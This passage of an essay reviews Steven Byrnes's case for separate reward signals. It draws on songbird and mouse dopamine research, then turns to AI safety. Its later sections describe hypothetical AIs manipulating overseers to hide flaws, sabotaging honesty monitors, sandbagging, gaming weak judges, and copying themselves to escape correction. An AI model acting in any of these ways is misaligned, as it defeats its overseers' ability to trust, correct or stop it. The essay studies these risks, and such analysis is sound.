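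The other study, by Jiaxuan Qi, Richard Mooney, John Pearson and colleagues at Duke University, used five young male birds, according to Nautilus' *What Birdsong Says About Motivation* (2025). Each bird practised alone in a soundproof room, and a machine-learning model scored thousands of its attempts. Duke Today's *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds When Their Song Practice Is Paying Off* (2025) reports that dopamine in the basal ganglia began to rise whenever a bird practised, however well or badly it sang. Dopamine rose further when the song was good for the bird's age, and somewhat less when the bird regressed.

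Qi and colleagues also gave birds drugs that blocked the action of either dopamine or acetylcholine in the basal ganglia. Acetylcholine is another chemical messenger, and it can trigger dopamine release there during singing. Learning practically stopped, but "the bird still sings a lot", Mooney told Duke Today.

### Is practice rewarding in itself?

A reward for any singing, good or bad, would mostly solve Byrnes's puzzle. In the earlier example, foraging was worth 4 a day and a beginner's song nothing. If every day of singing also brought a flat reward of 5, even the worst singer would practise, and better singing would still bring a higher reward. Hunger would have to make foraging more attractive from time to time, or the bird would starve. But one signal could both get the bird to practise and teach it to sing better, and the signal wouldn't need to grow as the song got worse.

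The rise in dopamine that Qi and colleagues found looks like such a reward, but their own drug experiment makes that doubtful. If dopamine in the song area kept a bird practising, blocking it should eventually have made him sing less, but it did not. He might have kept singing for a while out of habit, so the result isn't conclusive. Roeser and colleagues also saw dopamine rise in Area X during singing, but the neurons that carry dopamine there did not fire more overall. Something within Area X, possibly acetylcholine, may release the extra dopamine, so the rise need not be a reward signal from elsewhere in the brain.

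The study by Kasdin and colleagues cannot settle this, because they subtracted each day's average response to isolate the effect of quality. The remaining response reflects how each attempt compares with recent ones, and it averages about zero for good and bad singers alike. It can teach a bird to sing better, but it gives him no reason to practise instead of foraging.

None of these experiments found the second signal that Byrnes described, a reward for practising that is larger when the song is worse. In Qi and colleagues' birds, dopamine was higher for better singing. That doesn't refute him, because they measured dopamine in an area that learns the song, and he placed the second signal in whatever area decides how the bird spends its time. The second area that Roeser and colleagues recorded is not known to make that decision either. Adult finches also sing on their own long after they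 have mastered their song, which is hard to explain if practice becomes less rewarding as the song improves, unless they need practice to maintain it.

The evidence supports a separate signal for song quality but not Byrnes's statement that evolution found "exactly" his solution. His bird had a built-in circuit for judging its song, whereas a real finch judges its song against one it has memorised. *Correctness is its own reward*, a study of how birds might do this, describes a learner that must construct its own internal reward function. Byrnes suspected the judging happened in the brainstem. But an area of the bird's auditory cortex sends error signals to the dopamine neurons, according to Gadagkar, and the bird cannot learn its song without that area. At least in this case, the system that computes reward includes parts that learn.

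### Different dopamine signals in mammals

Different dopamine signals do not always mean different rewards. Ben Engelhard recorded dopamine neurons in mice performing a complicated decision-making task and took his puzzling results to Nathaniel Daw, a theorist at Princeton. The Transmitter reports that Daw first advised him to fit them to the standard prediction-error model. That was hard because different neurons responded to different features of the task while the mouse was navigating and deciding, although they responded much more alike when the reward came.

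Daw, Engelhard and their colleagues eventually proposed that each neuron signals a prediction error for its own share of the available information. Suppose a mouse's estimate of future reward is 5, of which 3 comes from its position and 2 from the cues it has seen. A new cue raises the second part to 4. The cue neurons then signal an error of +2 and the position neurons signal 0, which add up to the ordinary error of +2. The mouse is still learning from one reward, even though its neurons signal different errors.

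This is a good reason not to infer the number of reward signals from the number of kinds of dopamine response, as Byrnes was inclined to do. The model works less well for the finches. Engelhard's neurons differed mainly before the reward and responded similarly when it came, whereas the finches' two brain areas differed in their response to the outcome itself, a good or a spoiled syllable. The model also doesn't obviously explain why the same noise made birds avoid a syllable but attracted them to a perch.

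Greenstreet and colleagues reported in 2025 that some dopamine in mice acts as a teaching signal unrelated to value. The mice had to move one way or the other depending on a sound. In the tail of the striatum, part of the basal ganglia, dopamine reflected how unexpected the mouse's movement was, not how much reward it brought. This signal strengthened whatever pairing of sound and movement the mouse kept repeating, much like forming a habit. It could not teach a mouse which movement earned a reward, so it had to work alongside an ordinary reward signal.

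That result supports Byrnes's general view that the brain trains its different parts in different ways. However, the signal is not a second reward, because it does not rate outcomes as better or worse. Byrnes had conjectured that roughly the same part of the striatum receives a reward for noticing important things, but Greenstreet and colleagues found a different kind of signal there.

### Byrnes's narrower view

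Byrnes did not think that every conflict within a mind required another reward signal. A reader of his 2021 post asked whether the "parts" that some psychotherapists divide a person into might each have their own reward signal. He replied that his working theory of human social behaviour "does not involve multiple reward signals". Instead, he imagined innate rules in the hypothalamus or brainstem. If a person is in one state and imagines, through empathy, what someone else is feeling, a rule might trigger a certain reward and switch the person to another state. He added that he had not thought this through in any detail.

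In a 2023 note on *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, Byrnes kept the post's broad outline but said he had mostly changed his mind about which parts of the brain do what. In his later writing he describes one main reward function alongside other kinds of learning, which is closer to Silver and colleagues' position. On this view, the songbird's dedicated error signal is something of a special case, and Byrnes's biological objection rests mainly on the learning that brains do without reward.

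## Would separate reward signals make an AI safer?

Byrnes's third example in *Reward Is Not Enough* is an AGI trying to invent a better solar panel. One part of its network searches for good designs, and another chooses what to say to the people overseeing it. If both parts get the same reward signal, as in the obvious design, and that signal makes the AGI too keen on solar panels, the AGI may choose its words to manipulate the overseers into letting the work continue. Byrnes therefore suggests giving the word-choosing part its own reward, purely for clear and honest communication, or building that part in a quite different way.

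Suppose the AGI finds a flaw in the panel it is designing, and the overseers will stop the project if they hear of it. Say, with invented numbers, that a finished panel earns 10 units of reward and an honest report earns 4. If a single signal adds the two together, the AGI learns to hide the flaw because hiding it earns more. The designers could raise the reward for honesty to 11, but that would fail once a project earned 100. With separate signals, the part of the AGI that chooses words gets 4 for admitting the flaw and nothing for hiding it, however much the panel earns.

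Silver and colleagues' account of language gives Byrnes good reason to worry. They treat speech as a way to influence other agents to get more reward. A salesperson learns to adapt their language to maximise sales, and a politician to maximise votes. They also expect that an environment containing other learning agents may call for bluffing and hiding information. They use these examples to show how rich language is, but on their account a true sentence is no better than a false one that brings the same reward. Honesty can still be rewarded, since they mention long-term relationships that help an agent negotiate, but the agent has a reason to be honest only while the relationship brings more reward than lying would.

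### If the reward were perfect

Byrnes accepts that nobody would need separate signals if designers could shape an AGI's motivations precisely. The AGI would then want a better solar panel only as a way of helping people, and would choose its words for the same reason. He told Putz that for any motivation the AGI could understand, there is probably a reward signal that would produce it. But the signal might have to depend on what the AGI was thinking at that moment, which nobody knows how to read. He expects an AGI's motivations to always be slightly wrong, and certainly during training, when it is still learning that people exist.

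The honesty reward faces the same difficulty. Somebody has to compute it, and a judge who cannot tell an honest report from a convincing lie will sometimes reward the lie. Separate signals remove the AGI's motive to lie for the sake of the panel, but not its motive to please the judge. They also don't ensure that the speaking part knows the truth. If information about the flaw stays in the planning part, the speaking part can honestly report that it knows of no flaw. "I don't have a specific plan here," Byrnes writes, but he would be surprised if the best safe design used exactly the same reward for planning and for talking to people.

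### Would a divided agent be stable?

If the parts of an agent have different goals, the most capable part might try to remake the others. Byrnes answers that this need not happen, using a combination of himself and AlphaZero as an example. He would enjoy having the program and would not mind that it aims to win at chess rather than bring about world peace. He also would not train his early sensory areas on the reward that trains his planning, even if he could rewire his own brain, because he wants to see the world accurately.

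AlphaZero's winning at chess does not conflict with anything Byrnes wants, though, whereas an honest speaker would interfere with a planner whose project depends on a secret. Byrnes says he would want AlphaZero to share his goals if it were an arbitrarily powerful goal-seeking agent. He also gives an example closer to the solar-panel case. He knows that a narrow footbridge over a ravine is safe, but his brainstem makes him turn back, and he resents missing the rest of the walk. He concedes that the parts of an AGI might likewise start to trick or hack one another.

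Byrnes regards this as a familiar problem. He considers the line between an AGI and the software that inspects it arbitrary, so an honest speaking part resembles an outside monitor, and a planner might try to defeat either one. When a commenter objected that information should not flow back from a monitor to the AI, Byrnes agreed that strong barriers were probably better. With such barriers, the planner would need a complicated hacking project just to learn what the speaking part was doing.

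Whether separate reward signals make an AI safer depends largely on the stage of training. Early on, the planner is too incompetent to undermine anything. Byrnes hopes that late in training the AGI will be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and endorses the way its designers built it. He calls any gap between these stages the Fraught Valley, where the planner can sabotage the honest part but is not yet motivated to leave it alone.

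Byrnes explains in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* why he expects sabotage by default. He pictures the learning process as a demon that keeps editing the agent's desires to match the reward signal. An agent that understands this has reason to stop the demon, because its present goals are less likely to be met if it comes to want something else. Byrnes would likewise want to prevent a change in his brain that gradually made him stop loving his children.

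Designers can try to shorten the period when an AGI can defeat its monitors but does not yet have good motivations. Better barriers would keep the planner harmless for longer, although Byrnes doubts that any would hold against a superintelligence. Good motivations might also come sooner if the AGI learned about correction early and about itself late. But an AGI that learns everything from experience starts with no concept of a person, so designers cannot make it care about people on the first day. If it could defeat its monitors on day 60 of training, but designers could not give it good motivations until day 80, they would have to close a 20-day gap without knowing either date in advance. Byrnes thinks success is possible, but calls the task "a terrifying awful mess".

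### Several objectives for one agent

Other critics of "Reward is enough" wanted more than one reward for a different reason. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, summarise an argument that they and several colleagues published in full in 2022. They compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips causes a catastrophe. They propose giving an agent a separate reward for each objective, such as productivity, safety and obeying the law, along with a rule for trading these off.

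Silver and colleagues say that a single number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weights cannot always select the best compromise. For example, suppose one plan scores 10 for output and 0 for safety, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. If output has weight w and safety 1 − w, the first two plans score 10w and 10(1 − w), and one of these is always at least 5. The third plan always scores 4, so no choice of weights selects it, even if the user requires at least 3 on both measures.

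A designer could write that user's rule into a single reward, but the agent might then have to wait until the end of a task to find out whether it had met both thresholds, which would slow its learning. Separate scores also let an agent adapt more quickly when people's priorities change, but they require more computation. Sutton was unpersuaded when the group presented its work in 2015, and told them that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

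This proposal differs from Byrnes's, although the 2022 paper cites his dopamine post as evidence that brains have several objectives. Vamplew and colleagues want one agent to see every score and choose its actions, including its words, by weighing the scores together. Byrnes wants the part that speaks never to weigh honesty against solar panels. An agent that weighs all the scores could still hide the flaw in the solar panel if the trade-off favoured doing so. A rule that puts honesty before everything else would forbid that trade, but the agent would still use all its planning ability to meet the honesty standard while giving up as little as possible on its other objectives.

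### OpenAI's confessions

The closest experiment to Byrnes's suggestion came four years later. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of the language model GPT-5 Thinking to produce a second output after its answer. This "confession" lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep its reward for cheating and earn more by admitting it.

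OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure is a share of all cases, so the share of violations that it failed to confess must be higher. If half the answers broke an instruction, for instance, it would be nearly 9%. OpenAI attributes almost all the failures to confess to confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake that the model had not noticed.

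OpenAI also tested what happens when the judge can be fooled, by using a weak model to judge both outputs. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to label each sentence with the required number of words, whether or not the label was right. As training went on, the judge detected fewer of the faulty answers, but the confessions became more accurate, and eventually the model admitted nearly all its failures.

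Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* why the same judge could reward cheating on a task but honesty in a confession about it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a fake solution. Faking then earns more reward on average. Afterwards, a false confession might also fool the judge half the time, but a true one is easy to write and check because the model can point to how it cheated. If the judge accepts true confessions more than half the time, confessing honestly earns more. So an honesty reward may work even when nobody can compute a perfect one.

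Neither OpenAI post mentions Byrnes, and the design only partly matches his. The ordinary reward still trains the main answer, so the model can mislead a user there and admit it only afterwards. The same network also writes both outputs, so no barrier separates the planner from the honest speaker. Barak and colleagues see an advantage in sharing the network, because the model can draw on everything it computed while answering, including reasoning it never wrote down. This makes it less likely that the speaker won't know what the planner has done.

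OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, with limited computation and data. In the follow-up, training improved confessions on most tests but seemed to make them worse on a test for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In that test, the model had read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, it admitted giving wrong answers but did not clearly say it did so to stay under the limit. The overseers of a solar-panel AGI would need to know about this sort of motive.

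Barak and colleagues add that a model may honestly answer the questions people ask but leave out what nobody thought to ask about. Training does not penalize the model for confessing, but outside training, overseers who read a confession may stop the project. An AI with long-term plans would then have a reason to conceal them, and a model's report on an answer it has just written is weak evidence of what such an AI would do.

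### A reward that users can correct

Silver and Sutton returned to the choice of reward in a 2025 book chapter, which forecast an "era of experience" in which AI agents learn mainly from their own actions rather than from human data. They repeated that a single simple reward might be enough to produce broad intelligence. But they acknowledged it was not obvious that such an agent would do what its users wanted, and they sketched a remedy.

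In their sketch, a neural network computes the reward from measurements of the world, and the user's goal determines which measurements count. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user also reports how satisfied they are, which adjusts the network. If the agent got the user to walk to exhaustion, for example, their complaints would shift weight from steps to sleep. The agent learns from plentiful measurements, and occasional human feedback keeps the reward in line with the user's goal.

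This plan is attractive because nobody has to write down the right reward in advance. The agent also learns from what happens, so it can find good methods that a human judge would not have recognised beforehand. Silver argued on a podcast that such a system could avoid the paperclip catastrophe, because it would change course as soon as the growing number of paperclips began to distress people. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

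### Why Byrnes thinks correction would fail

Byrnes replied in April 2025. He agreed that powerful AI would probably learn in roughly this way, but thought the plan for its motivations would fail. His main objection was that it would lead to specification gaming, in which an AI earns high reward through behaviour its designer did not want. An AI that maximised measured fitness might force its user to exercise, and one that maximised reported satisfaction might pressure or manipulate the user into reporting it. Byrnes was not sure he had understood the two-level design. If he had, he thought every reward the network could choose would be dangerous when maximised by a powerful agent, so choosing among them cleverly would not help.

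Byrnes also expected goal misgeneralisation, in which a learner's goals no longer match its reward function in new situations. An agent that plans ahead judges a new plan by its learned value function, because it hasn't yet received any reward for that plan. People do the same when they refuse an addictive drug that would be highly rewarding but conflicts with their present values. Some people with addictions even take medicine that blocks the reward. That is admirable in a person, but an AI might similarly rewrite its reward function to protect goals its designers never intended. Reward can correct a bad plan only after the agent has carried it out, which is too late if the plan was to escape human control.

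RL researchers already deal with both problems by watching for bad behaviour, switching the agent off, changing something and trying again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time and to make a lot of money. This approach stops working when an AI can foresee the correction and plan around it. The AI might behave well under observation while copying itself somewhere its designers cannot reach. This is the Fraught Valley again, and Silver's answer about paperclips does not deal with it, because it works only if the signs of distress arrive in time and the AI lets them change its reward.

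In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (July 2026), Byrnes grants for the sake of argument that weaker AIs will misbehave openly first, but he disputes the hope that researchers will learn from them. He cites a program evolved to play five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, which won by requesting moves so far away that its opponent crashed. A programmer can block that trick, but the program still has no aim except winning. Byrnes says that researchers have had such systems for decades and have learned to contain them but not to give them good intentions. His history is fair, but a program that has no representation of people is a poor subject for experiments on good intentions, so past failure is limited evidence about what researchers could learn from more capable AIs.

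### From architecture to the reward function

In 2021, Byrnes proposed protecting against wireheading mainly through an agent's architecture, and wrote that brains keep much of their processing away from the main reward signal "for precisely this reason". In 2025, a commenter suggested that evolution might have given the brain a complicated structure to prevent reward hacking. Byrnes replied that he knew of no case of evolution fine-tuning the brain's architecture or learning algorithms for that purpose. He thought that editing the reward function was enough in the environment where humans evolved.

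The two views are more compatible than they first appear. Byrnes still described a brain that learns by prediction and plans with what it has learned, which is already a division of labour, and he had never thought wireheading inevitable. But his emphasis changed, and he now attributes human kindness largely to an unusual reward function that responds to what a person is thinking as well as what they do. Such a reward requires some way of reading thoughts, so it also depends partly on architecture.

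An AI designer cannot simply repeat what evolution did. Byrnes cites an estimate that evolution used as much computation as training GPT-5 from scratch a quadrillion times. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, he argues that nobody knows how to write a reward function that a powerful agent could maximise in the real world with good results. He thinks adding objectives does not solve this, because an AI that wanted a mixture of paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips.

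He is equally doubtful about using a trained model as the reward function, which Silver and Sutton propose and OpenAI does with confessions. He expects a strong learner to find strange inputs that the model scores highly. When a commenter suggested that a capable enough judge could resist such inputs, Byrnes pointed to an attack on KataGo, a superhuman Go program. Researchers had trained an opponent with less than 14% of KataGo's computation, and it won more than 97% of games by getting KataGo to blunder. OpenAI's weak-judge result is some evidence against Byrnes's view, because confessions improved even though the model could fool the judge. But honesty was the easiest way to earn reward in that test, and it might not be for an AI with a lot to hide.

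Byrnes excludes today's language models from his 2026 argument because he thinks they get most of their behaviour from imitating people and only a little from RL. His targets include Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, and Sutton's Oak Lab. He calls their approach terrifying but not certain to be fatal. He thinks a safe reward function probably exists, and he studies human compassion hoping to find one. He wants researchers to stop making these systems more powerful until somebody has a much better plan.

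Sutton replied on X to the April 2025 criticism, and he and Byrnes argued there. In the 2026 post, Byrnes answers two objections that he says were mainly inspired by Sutton. The first is that people should simply be kind to AGIs, which would then be kind in return. Byrnes answers that many Native American groups were generous to European colonists and suffered terribly anyway. The second is that choosing an AGI's reward function violates its autonomy. Byrnes replies that he did not choose his innate drives towards friendship and love, and he considers himself free. He adds that an AGI has no natural reward function, so its designers have to write one.
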